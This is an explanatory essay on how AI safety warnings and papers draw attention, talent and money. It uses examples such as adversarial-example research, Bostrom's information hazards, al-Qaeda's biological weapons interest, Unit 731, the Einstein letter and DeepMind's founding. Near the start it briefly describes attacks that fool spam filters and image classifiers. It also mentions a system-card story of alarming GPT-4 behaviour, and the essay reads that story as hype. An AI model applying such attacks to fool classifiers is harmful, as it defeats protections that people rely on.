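# How AI safety publications draw attention, talent and money beyond their technical content

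## How a publication can matter beyond its technical content

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) might cause harm and how to prevent it. People who work on it publish research papers, tests of new models, public warnings and, occasionally, announcements that a company will not release a model. Most discussion of these publications is about whether the method works or the argument holds, but people also react to the mere fact of publication. A student might choose a research topic after seeing a headline, and an investor might ask for a meeting after hearing that a technology frightens its own makers. These reactions can make AI safer, but they can also send people and money towards the technology the author warned about.

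Research on fooling machine-learning systems is a small example. A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email, and an adversarial example is an input altered to make the classifier get it wrong. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work on the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter while leaving it readable. Over the next decade the field gained a taxonomy of attacks, a journal special issue and a regular workshop. Then, in 2014, Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks, which are neural networks with many layers, could misidentify an image after changes too slight for a person to see. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in the two years before they wrote. The security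 researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) keeps a reading guide that by late 2019 pointed to over 1,000. That list held 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, and a Waseda group that continues it with an automatic filter had found another 2,806 papers by September 2026.

None of this proves that the 2014 paper caused the growth. Deep learning was booming anyway, and somebody would probably have attacked deep networks eventually. The paper also contained something new, since the earlier attacks had fooled simpler programs. And Biggio and Roli, who had worked on the subject before 2014, had some interest in reminding readers that it was older. Still, they describe a pattern that is hard to explain by content alone. A growing number of the newer papers dated the field from 2014, and their authors rediscovered phenomena already explored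 in older work, which had been in print for years without drawing them to the subject.

The attention effect of a publication or release is whatever it changes because people notice it, as distinct from what its technical content lets them do. A rough test is to imagine that a journal printed the title, the authors and the abstract, and lost the rest. Whatever would have happened anyway is mostly attention effect. ("Mostly", because an abstract that reports a success also tells readers that success is possible, which is itself useful to know.)

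Attention works partly through salience, meaning how readily a possibility comes to mind when people choose what to work on, fund or regulate. It also depends on prestige, the standing that makes people notice and trust an author's or institution's work more than the same work from someone unknown. Prestige does not guarantee a hearing, however. Fortune (2026) compared the reception of several similar warnings by people leaving AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in neural networks, quit Google in May 2023 to warn about the technology, but there was no public backlash at the time and data centres were not yet a political issue. When two senior OpenAI researchers left in May 2024, much of the public read the company's troubles as an internal corporate story. A resignation in February 2026 came almost exactly when, by Fortune's account, the mood turned. This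 is a journalist's explanation after the fact, and several things changed at once, but it suggests that how much attention a publication gets depends heavily on circumstances at the time, which an author can neither choose nor easily foresee.

### Data, ideas and attention

The usual vocabulary for this sort of harm comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). The paper defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It sorts these hazards by what passes from one person to another, and three of its categories matter here.

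A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. In Bostrom's example, a suitably prepared developer may need no guidance beyond the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, and can work out the details alone. Sometimes just demonstrating that a bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one and succeed.

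An attention hazard is the added risk from drawing notice to a potent idea or data that is already "known". Bostrom explains that an adversary who wants the most effective way to do harm has countless options to search through, and anyone who singles out a few as especially worrying shortens the search. If a government talks mainly about defending against viruses, it may signal to an enemy that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better defenders identify their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. Bostrom therefore argues that it is a mistake to treat an idea as harmless to discuss because it is already public, since further discussion draws more attention to it.

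Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom recalls *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Announcing that something is being withheld creates the same problem, as OpenAI found with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

Bostrom's categories fit AI imperfectly. They cover only true information, whereas much of the argument about AI publicity concerns exaggeration. They also focus on an adversary who means harm and lacks direction. Most people attracted by AI publicity are engineers, founders and investors who mean no harm, and if they add to the danger, it is by speeding up development. "Attention effect" is a broader and more neutral term than "attention hazard" because it includes exaggerated claims, well-meaning newcomers,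 and benefits as well as risks.

### Talent, money, research direction and legitimacy

Attention has to pass through somebody's decisions before it changes a technology. Four channels recur in the cases that follow.

A publication's most direct effect beyond its technical content is to attract talent. People enter a field, change jobs or found a company because a publication made the subject look important or exciting. The adversarial-example literature did this on a small scale, although most of the people it drew in were already machine-learning researchers.

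Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how hype about a technology makes investors feel that a window of opportunity is closing, so they fear missing out and commit quickly. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work humans can do. The vagueness of that goal helps attract money. Unlike a narrow technology such as insulin, which can plainly fail, a promise to transform civilisation at some unstated date is nearly impossible to check in the meantime, and it appeals to many kinds of investor. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that venture capitalists like to back projects that claim to safeguard humanity's future, including AI safety projects, because they can then present a gamble as a duty. If that is right, a warning about AI can raise money for AI quite directly. However, the paper is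 theoretical and openly hostile to the industry. It draws on statements and documents from AGI's leading promoters, which show how they talk but not how much money any given statement moved.

A publication can also have a less visible effect by changing which problems researchers already in a field choose to work on. The attention it draws can then narrow the field as well as enlarge it. After 2014, a growing share of papers on adversarial examples dealt mainly with deep networks, and Biggio and Roli complained that the rush had spread misconceptions about how to evaluate the security of learning systems in general.

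The last channel is legitimacy: a publication can make a subject respectable. This matters because of what Bostrom's paper calls signaling hazard, another of its categories. Some topics attract cranks, and serious academics avoid them for fear of looking flaky. Those who persist may suffer undeserved damage to their reputations. Society also loses, because the ablest researchers stay away or protect themselves with needless formalism and expensive equipment that cranks find hard to imitate. A publication by someone with prestige can reduce the reputational risk for everyone else, even if it contains no new results. Legitimacy is also the hardest channel to trace, because people rarely record when they stopped being embarrassed to work on a subject.

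An effect through any of these channels may be smaller than it looks, because someone else might have brought it about without the publication. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours discusses this idea, known as replaceability, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Had the surgeon chosen another career, somebody else would probably have taken the post, so the surgeon's true contribution is less than 100 lives. But it isn't necessarily zero, because the hospital might have failed to fill the post or hired someone worse, and the replacement's own choices would have changed too. The size of the reduction is usually unknown, and a large harm cut in half would still be large. The organisation wrote the piece partly to apologise for having presented the idea too simply,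 including as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. Similarly, if someone else would have published the same work, its author deserves less credit or blame, but it is hard to estimate how much less.

### Warnings that work as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats, and so reinforces, inflated claims about a technology's power. For example, a critic who says that a product will enslave humanity concedes that it works extremely well. Vice applied the term, from Vinsel's essay *You're Doing it Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*, to talk of social media, biogenetics and AI ruining us all.

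According to Quanta Magazine (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (a document in which a company describes a model's training, failures and safety problems) includes a story about the model's alarming behaviour but omits the prompts and interventions by which humans brought it about. Popular speakers, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, have retold the story to large audiences. Leaving out the human role makes the model seem both more frightening and more capable. Companies issue these cards voluntarily, and the essay suggests that a company might make its own product sound scarier than it is because doing so is better advertising than any it could buy.

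Much of the writing on warnings about AI doesn't separate whether they were meant as marketing from whether they worked as marketing. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls the industry's talk of danger a paradoxical marketing strategy that has worked brilliantly. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes both claims in the title *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, and contrasts AI companies with the tobacco firms of the 1950s. Those firms answered bad evidence by sowing doubt and calling for more research, whereas AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), critics interviewed by the BBC say the warnings also distract from harms already under way, such as environmental damage and exploited labour. One of these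 critics, the linguist Emily Bender, sees a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power.

Whether a company's warnings about AI are sincere is a separate question from whether it benefits from them. A company might talk up danger cynically and gain nothing, or even lose customers and invite regulation, while a sincere warning might attract investors. Religion News Service reports an argument by the writer Adam Becker that even people who sincerely predict AI doom feed the pro-AI sentiment they are trying to challenge, because they also portray the technology as all-powerful.

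The two questions also call for different evidence. To judge a motive, one would look at what executives say in private and what they give up for their stated beliefs, and it helps to know what they have seen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that insiders at the AI companies regard the danger as real, partly because they work with unreleased models weeks before the public does and see early signs of later models months ahead. Outsiders who hear a catastrophic warning from a company spending hundreds of billions to go faster tend to suspect hypocrisy or salesmanship. Neither impression is evidence of whether the warning brought in any money. To judge that, one has to find out who noticed the warning, what they then did, and whether they would have done it anyway. A rising share price or a large funding round is weak evidence, since people were also buying the products.

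People also mix in a third question, whether the danger is real. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and its website has a page titled *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They answer no, and add that arguing about the schemes of corporate executives can't show whether AI research is on track to kill us. That seems right, and it applies to publicity too, since a warning can be true and sincere and also be excellent advertising.

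### When attention helps

Attention also helps people whose job is to reduce the danger. Regulators cannot act on a risk they have never heard of, and defenders need to know which weaknesses to fix first. After 2014, a growing number of papers on adversarial examples proposed countermeasures. Each of the four channels can bring people and money into safety work, or make that work respectable, just as it can for work on capabilities (what AI systems are able to do).

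There is some direct evidence that publicity changes minds, at least in the short term. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared matched survey answers from 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard University about the Yudkowsky and Soares book. Participants estimated the probability that unimpeded AI development would end in human extinction or severe disempowerment. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. After the event the median estimate was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The audience had chosen to attend, one of the two researchers had co-written the book, and the survey did not follow up on what anyone did about their opinions. Still, the contrast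 between newcomers and experts fits the idea that publicity mainly affects people who had not yet thought much about the risk.

People newly persuaded that AI could be enormously powerful may write to a legislator, retrain as safety researchers, or join a company building it because they believe careful people should get there first. An author has little control over which they choose. Bostrom acknowledged that efforts to study a risk might do more harm than good, but wrote that "one likes to believe" they reduce it on balance. For the cases that follow, it is unclear whether the net effect was good or bad.

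## Warnings about biological and nuclear weapons that drew interest in them

People who worry that a warning can backfire often cite two episodes from the history of biological weapons, both described in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). Western powers publicly renounced germ warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Japan inferred that they thought germ weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use some. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. Neither episode involved a leak of technical secrets. There is evidence for both accounts, but the events were more complicated than this summary.

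### Al-Qaeda and the American warnings

The evidence about al-Qaeda comes mainly from two second-hand computers. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought them in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller claimed that thieves had taken them from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, who died in an American airstrike that November. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna describe the contents in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy. One file was a message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, the Egyptian surgeon who became Osama bin Laden's deputy, dated 15 April 1999.

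Al-Zawahiri summarised a book he had been reading about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda's enemies had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but that his own side noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. He also believed that germs were as destructive as nuclear weapons, that victims would multiply for days before anyone detected an attack, and that an attack would be very hard to defend against.

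Such direct evidence is rare because people seldom write down why they became interested in a subject. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to mislead him. His explanation closely matches Bostrom's description of an attention hazard.

It is unclear which expressions of concern al-Zawahiri had in mind. The usual candidate is a November 1997 television appearance in which William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, calls this prediction greatly exaggerated and takes al-Zawahiri's remark to refer to it. Pita and Gunaratna say only that it possibly does. A photograph of Cohen with the sugar also allegedly turned up in Afghanistan, but that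 allegation comes from an earlier book by Leitenberg, so it isn't independent support for his interpretation.

Probably no single broadcast drew al-Zawahiri's interest to biological weapons. He was writing seventeen months after Cohen's broadcast and didn't name Cohen in the passage that Pita and Gunaratna quote, and his word "repeatedly" suggests a series of warnings. The foreword to Leitenberg's monograph traces official American statements about the spread of biological weapons, including to terrorists, back to around 1990. Cohen himself made the point on other occasions. In *William S. Cohen*, an interview for the American television series Frontline, he called biological warfare a threat of today as well as tomorrow, and said that the number of countries developing such weapons was bound to rise as information spread on the internet.

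George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, gave a different explanation in his memoirs. According to Pita and Gunaratna, he thought al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. This was an attack rather than a warning, and it showed that a private group could carry out such an attack. Tenet had seen far more intelligence than any outside historian. But he was explaining al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction generally, while al-Zawahiri was writing about biological and chemical weapons, so both could be right.

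Neither explanation accounts for al-Qaeda's earlier interest in nuclear weapons, however. Wesley (2005), in *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, relies partly on the court testimony of a defector who helped al-Qaeda try to buy uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994, before the Tokyo attack and years before Cohen's bag of sugar. Wesley also uses a manuscript by a purported member of the group's ruling council, which describes the leaders debating how to deter the United States and choosing nuclear weapons as the most convincing deterrent. Swindlers apparently cheated them more than once, and the nuclear effort stalled. Wesley dates the biological programme to around 1999 and suggests that frustration with the nuclear one may have been a reason for it.

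The warnings may well have turned al-Qaeda's existing ambition towards chemical and biological weapons. According to the Long War Journal (2005), al-Zawahiri complained in 1999 that the organisation had been slow to see the value of these weapons, as opposed to nuclear ones. The shift was partly under way already, since Abu Khabab, who later led the new project, had been doing such work on his own. Lewis and colleagues are probably right if they mean that American concern helped to start the biological work, but a reader could easily take them to mean that it created the wish for mass killing, which it did not.

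Very little came of the project. The ruling council approved it on 7 May 1999 with a budget of between $2,000 and $4,000. Leitenberg reports that within months al-Zawahiri considered it "wasted effort and money". He then turned to a Pakistani microbiologist, Rauf Ahmed, who failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, complained about the lack of funds, and lost the job in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, took over and worked near Kandahar until the invasion. Leitenberg reviewed the declassified documents and concluded that the group appears never to have obtained a pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money, also failed in its attempts at biological weapons.

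Some specialists think this understates the programme. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen led the American government's efforts after the September 2001 attacks to find out what al-Qaeda could do. His *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* describes a sophisticated anthrax project that al-Zawahiri ran personally, probably as a substitute for a nuclear bomb. Harmouch (2025) writes in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them, but does not specify whether the strains were dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Harmouch also counts ricin laboratories in Iraq as part of al-Qaeda's record, whereas Leitenberg reports that American forces sampled the camp at the centre of those claims and found no ricin. Leitenberg's account seems better supported, at least for the period before 2002, but Mowatt-Larssen is right that a lack of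 information about a secret programme is weak evidence that it was harmless.

Al-Zawahiri was drawn to these weapons partly because he had mistakenly gathered from the enemy's warnings that they were easy to make. His own people could not make them. Even Mowatt-Larssen thinks al-Qaeda probably learned from its anthrax work that such weapons are harder to handle than they look. It would be rash to conclude that an exaggerated warning did some good by sending a dangerous group after something beyond its reach, because the project was unfinished. Al-Qaeda was still recruiting when an invasion, launched for other reasons, closed the laboratory.

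The same warnings also reached a much larger audience of American officials and legislators. According to the foreword to Leitenberg's monograph, the federal government committed almost $30 billion to biodefence in the four years after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, with next to no analysis of the threat. The letters, which Leitenberg is confident al-Qaeda did not send, surely account for much more of that spending than Cohen's warning with the bag of sugar does.

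### The Geneva Protocol and Shiro Ishii

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, prohibited the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods". Japan signed it but did not ratify it until 1970. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a review article, reports that Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army surgeon and major, began lobbying his superiors for a biological weapons programme in 1932, inspired by the Japanese delegation's report on the Protocol. Ishii argued that these weapons must have significant potential, because otherwise nobody would have prohibited them.

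The army gave Ishii two small research facilities in Japanese-occupied Manchuria, in north-east China. By the end of the decade his organisation, Unit 731, had a large complex outside the city of Harbin, which eventually employed about 3,000 people. The unit experimented on prisoners, an estimated 3,000 of whom died there. Japanese forces used biological weapons across China, killing or injuring tens or hundreds of thousands of people, mostly civilians. If the Protocol suggested the weapon to Ishii, the attention it drew did more harm than in any other case here.

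The evidence that the ban gave Ishii the idea is thinner than the story's popularity suggests. Lewis and colleagues cite a single work by the historian Carus. The 2025 review gives no source beside its account of Ishii's reasoning, and neither publication quotes anything Ishii wrote. Even if he said exactly what the review attributes to him, he said it while asking for money. If he already wanted a laboratory, he could have cited European fear of these weapons because it might persuade a general. The argument does seem to have persuaded somebody, so the ban may have changed what his superiors were willing to fund, whatever first gave Ishii the idea.

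He also argued that Japan risked falling behind, which the review says he concluded after studying what other countries were doing. It is impossible to tell now which argument mattered more.

Germ warfare wasn't a new idea in 1925. German agents had tried to infect horses and other animals with anthrax and glanders during the First World War. The Soviet Union set up a formal research programme in the same year as the Protocol. Britain followed in 1936, after intelligence reports about German work, and the United States in 1943. All of these governments had scientists, money and enemies, and they chose to pursue germ warfare without Ishii's help. Japan would probably have had some sort of programme by the 1940s without him too. But its early start, its size and its use of human beings seem to have depended a good deal on Ishii himself.

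The British decision was a response to an intelligence warning about a German programme. According to the review, that programme remained small and scattered and was never a priority. Britain's work soon went well beyond Germany's.

The Protocol's drafting made Ishii's inference more dangerous than it needed to be. It banned the use of these weapons but not research or production, and it had no means of verification or enforcement, so anyone who took the ban as a recommendation was free to develop them. This is more an argument for stronger treaties than for silence about the weapons. According to the review, the Protocol has been a qualified success, since most signatories have kept to its spirit.

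Ishii's reputation also helped him after the war. American officials granted him and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in exchange for their research data, before knowing how much data there was or what it was worth.

### Einstein's letter and the silence of the journals

The physicists who worried about a German atomic bomb in 1939 wanted to draw the US government's attention to the subject. In January of that year, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had reported that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced much lighter elements. Lise Meitner identified the cause as fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, and the discovery became widely known among physicists. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to the United States, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt with advice from Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner. The letter warned that Germany might develop atomic bombs and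 suggested that the United States begin its own work. Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939.

The 1939 Einstein–Szilard letter to President Roosevelt contained little that would have surprised a nuclear physicist. Szilard needed the president to notice what specialists already knew, and for that he needed Einstein's name. The letter is a clear example of prestige drawing attention that technical content alone could not. It was a warning, but Szilard wanted Roosevelt to respond by pursuing the weapon, so it makes little sense to call the result a backfire.

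The influence of Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt is easy to overstate. A blog post titled *The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012) reproduces a later letter, which Einstein wrote in 1940 to the intermediary who had arranged a meeting between scientists and officials the previous October. Einstein explained that he had thought it his duty to tell the administration that uranium research might have results of national importance. He also repeated that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, son of a senior German official, was collaborating with chemists who worked on uranium at one of Germany's Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes. He would hardly have needed to remind anyone if the first letter had started a large programme. The full-scale American project began about three years after that letter, and a British report of 1941, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, probably did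 more to bring it about. Germany, whose research the physicists had warned about, never came close to a bomb.

By 1940 physicists in Britain and the United States had begun to keep their fission results out of the journals. This was sensible, but Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that the results were missing. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron striking them, and their report appeared in the American journal Physical Review in 1940. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog, says the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists but then more or less disappeared from public view.

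According to the New York Review of Books, citing David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, Flyorov was already convinced that the Soviet Union had to resume the nuclear research that the war had interrupted, but neither his colleagues nor government officials agreed. Then he found that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

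Few other readers could have made this inference, because noticing the absence required knowing what the journals should have contained. Flyorov had the training to know that, and he was looking for mentions of his own discovery.

The reviewer thinks it unclear whether Flyorov's letter would have made a difference by itself. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, instead attributes the Kremlin's interest in its own physicists to Soviet intelligence, which learned shortly after the German invasion of June 1941 that Britain and the United States were making massive efforts to build a fission weapon. Stalin authorised new research in September 1942, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*. That was five months after Flyorov wrote, so the timing fits either explanation. An anniversary note in Scientific Russia adds that the authorities recalled Flyorov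 from the front in 1943 because intelligence had by then confirmed the Western project. The silence of the journals seems to have made Flyorov more insistent, but people seem to have listened to him because of the intelligence reports.

Soviet scientists knew without being told that a bomb might be possible. In an interview for the Nuclear Museum, Holloway describes how Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton worked out the conditions for a chain reaction in papers of 1939 and 1940, then estimated how much material a bomb would need in a paper that the German invasion kept from publication. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941), Maslov urged the military to take up atomic energy and supported the case with recent research papers, most of them from abroad. The open literature had therefore drawn attention to the possibility before anyone could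 read meaning into a halt in publication, but it had not persuaded the people with money. That April, the Radium Institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences gave its opinion on a proposal by Maslov and a colleague to use uranium as an explosive, and its expert wrote that practical use of nuclear energy was a more or less distant prospect.

Officials had no reason to believe that an atomic bomb would work soon enough to matter in a war until they saw evidence that a rival was spending heavily on one. Even then, the Soviet project remained modest until the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945. Stalin then made it a high-priority industrial effort, and on 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, he set up a special committee to direct it. The bombing was a clear example of an idea hazard, and it was more convincing than any document could have been.

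Flyorov's case shows that withholding a result can give something away, but it doesn't show that the physicists chose wrongly. By keeping their measurements out of print, they gave away a hint, which Soviet agents were confirming in much more detail. Still, a sudden gap in a busy field is conspicuous, and the physicists would have left less of a trace if they had never published on the subject.

### The H5N1 influenza papers of 2011

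H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but is often fatal when it does. Laboratories had confirmed 860 human cases, including 454 deaths, between 2003 and the time Lewis and colleagues wrote. Mild cases often go unrecorded, so the true death rate is lower. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his group in the Netherlands had altered the virus so that it became contagious among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had also concluded from a different experiment that H5N1 might be able to spread between people. Both groups had submitted papers to journals.

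The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed the papers and recommended against publishing them as they stood. Critics thought the researchers should never have run the experiments, and feared that publication would make it much easier for someone to create a damaging strain. Defenders replied that the mutations already existed in wild bird flu, though not all in one strain, and that people monitoring outbreaks needed to know which to look for. Influenza researchers paused this kind of work while American and Dutch officials met with the World Health Organization and scientific societies. The Dutch government tried to use export controls to hold back the work. Both papers appeared in 2012, and most of the research eventually resumed under new policies for vetting proposals before funding them.

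In this case, most of the people who noticed were in a position to do something useful, and they did. Publicity alone didn't cause the pause, since the board was reacting to the papers' contents and would have had concerns without any press coverage. But a committee's private concerns rarely bring several governments and the World Health Organization into talks within months. The attention made oversight a political matter, and it outlasted the argument over these two papers.

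The same publicity may also have done harm that nobody can see. Lewis and colleagues argue that trying to make information secret at a late stage is counterproductive, partly for much the same reasons Bostrom gave about hidden ideas, and partly because a loud public dispute rewards scientists who want notoriety or citations. They do not report that anyone with bad intentions took up the H5N1 work, but a hostile programme that started this way would keep quiet about it, whereas committees publish their minutes. The public knows what al-Zawahiri was reading in 1999 only because a reporter bought a computer that held the evidence. Any tally of the effects of attention will therefore tend to undercount the bad ones.

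Lewis and colleagues' article describes a case in which experts disagreed about whether to publish. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a genetic change to mousepox let the virus kill vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which raised the fear that someone would try a similar change on the human disease. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, partly so that other laboratories would not produce the same result by accident. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it made clear that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs. Others thought it should never have been published.

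In 2013 another group reported a new type of botulinum toxin that it said existing antitoxins could not neutralise. As a precaution, and with the journal's agreement, the group withheld the genetic sequence that encodes the toxin, so few other laboratories could check the claim or work on a treatment. When the group eventually shared its bacteria, other researchers found that the sequence was less distinctive than reported and that existing antitoxins did work.

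### Whether the audience was able, and whether it was hostile

Much of the difference in outcomes comes from the ability of the people who receive the information. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same information can be dangerous if a hostile state has it but harmless to give a would-be bioterrorist, who may lack the money, equipment and practical skill to use it. Discussing an easy idea does little harm when the enemies are few and sophisticated, because they will probably find it themselves, but it may be worth keeping quiet when they are many and unsophisticated, because many of them would never have thought of it.

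Publicity can have the largest effect on a capable audience that has not yet thought of an idea. Al-Qaeda fits this description only in part. If al-Zawahiri's message is accurate, its leaders did need somebody to point out the idea, but carrying it out proved harder. In the Soviet Union, the physicists had the idea and the skill but not the government's support. The Japanese army of 1932 had the most dangerous combination of the three. It had doctors, laboratories and an occupied territory to work in, and apparently no great interest in germ warfare until Ishii pressed the case. However, the evidence that publicity had this effect is weakest in Ishii's case.

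The effect of a warning depends less on whether its audience is hostile than one might expect. The only atomic bombs used in war came from a government that Szilard and Einstein trusted and had deliberately alerted. The officials who dealt with H5N1 were just as able and as friendly towards the scientists, but they slowed the research down. In 1939 the physicists had warned Roosevelt about a weapon that Germany might build first, and a few years earlier British intelligence had warned its own government about German germ warfare. Each government decided to build the weapon it had been warned about. In 2011 most of the alarm was about the H5N1 experiments, and no rival government was racing to repeat them, so officials could pause the work without fearing that someone else would finish it first.

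## Warnings about superintelligence and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Superintelligence is AI that greatly surpasses human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was writing about it in the 2000s, when most AI researchers thought the idea too silly to discuss. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, both had founders who thought superintelligence could be catastrophic but set out to build it anyway. Some people who work on AI safety believe that the warnings helped to create both companies. Emails from the time support parts of this story, but other parts depend on what a participant remembered years later or on guesses from who knew whom.

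### Shane Legg and the start of DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, came to expect human-level AI years before he met the other two. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he formed this belief around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use both would therefore become increasingly valuable, and he thought people would probably find them. He reasoned that during the 2020s it should be possible to train a program on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. TIME reports that Legg took his prediction seriously enough to begin a doctorate in AI in 2003.

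This is Legg's own recollection, but a 2011 blog post documents the forecast. In the post, which Patel read to him, Legg "once again" left his prediction unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. At least as Legg retells it, Kurzweil's argument is a prediction about trends and contains no warning.

Yudkowsky's influence on Legg's thinking is harder to establish. They moved in some of the same circles. In a 2011 interview with LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded, Legg put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, but DeepMind already existed by then. Legg told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety since long before DeepMind. Yudkowsky was one of the few people writing about the subject in those years, so some influence is likely, though this is an inference. But Legg credits Kurzweil with the forecast that sent him back to university.

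Legg met Demis Hassabis, now DeepMind's chief executive, in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. That year Legg gave a talk predicting that superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, described the talk in a 2026 interview with Tim Ferriss, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. In an online video of the talk, Legg explains that algorithms, data and computers are all improving, then smiles as he warns that the result may threaten humanity and escape its control. When somebody in the audience objects that he has offered no antidote, Legg giggles and replies, "How do we stop it?" Mallaby attributes the laughter to the absurdity of contemplating annihilation, since people laugh at absurd things.

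In the same interview, Mallaby said that this talk "caused the foundation of DeepMind". His opinion deserves some weight because he interviewed Hassabis at length, but it is a biographer's passing judgement, and a video of the talk can't confirm it. The talk also combined a warning with a forecast that machines would overtake people in about twenty years, and the forecast might have made even an unworried listener want to start a company.

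Hassabis, Legg and Hassabis's childhood friend Mustafa Suleyman then needed money, but few investors were interested. According to a passage of Mallaby's book that Ferriss read aloud, the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who told Mallaby that AGI was really about "finding God's algorithm". In the Spectator article *The end is nigh*, Alton credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, has also said that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind to get funding. Neither Alton nor Altman took part in the introduction, so their accounts are second-hand, though nobody cited here seems to dispute them.

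People can make introductions without publishing warnings. Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to a rich man willing to listen counts as an attention effect only because he had met both through his work on a subject that most scientists avoided. How much difference the introduction made depends on whether DeepMind would have found another backer, which was far from certain given how the search had been going.

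DeepMind also made it more respectable to worry about AGI. In *DeepMind* (2022), a set of excerpts from the company's podcast, Legg recalls that ten or twelve years earlier the notion of AGI was "lunatic fringe", and researchers would roll their eyes and walk away. It was especially hard to hire people to work on safety. DeepMind's first safety recruit, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but agreed to work on it only part-time, because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his career. Bostrom called this kind of reputational risk a signaling hazard. Legg thinks DeepMind lent the field some credibility by having a safety group from the start and publishing its papers.

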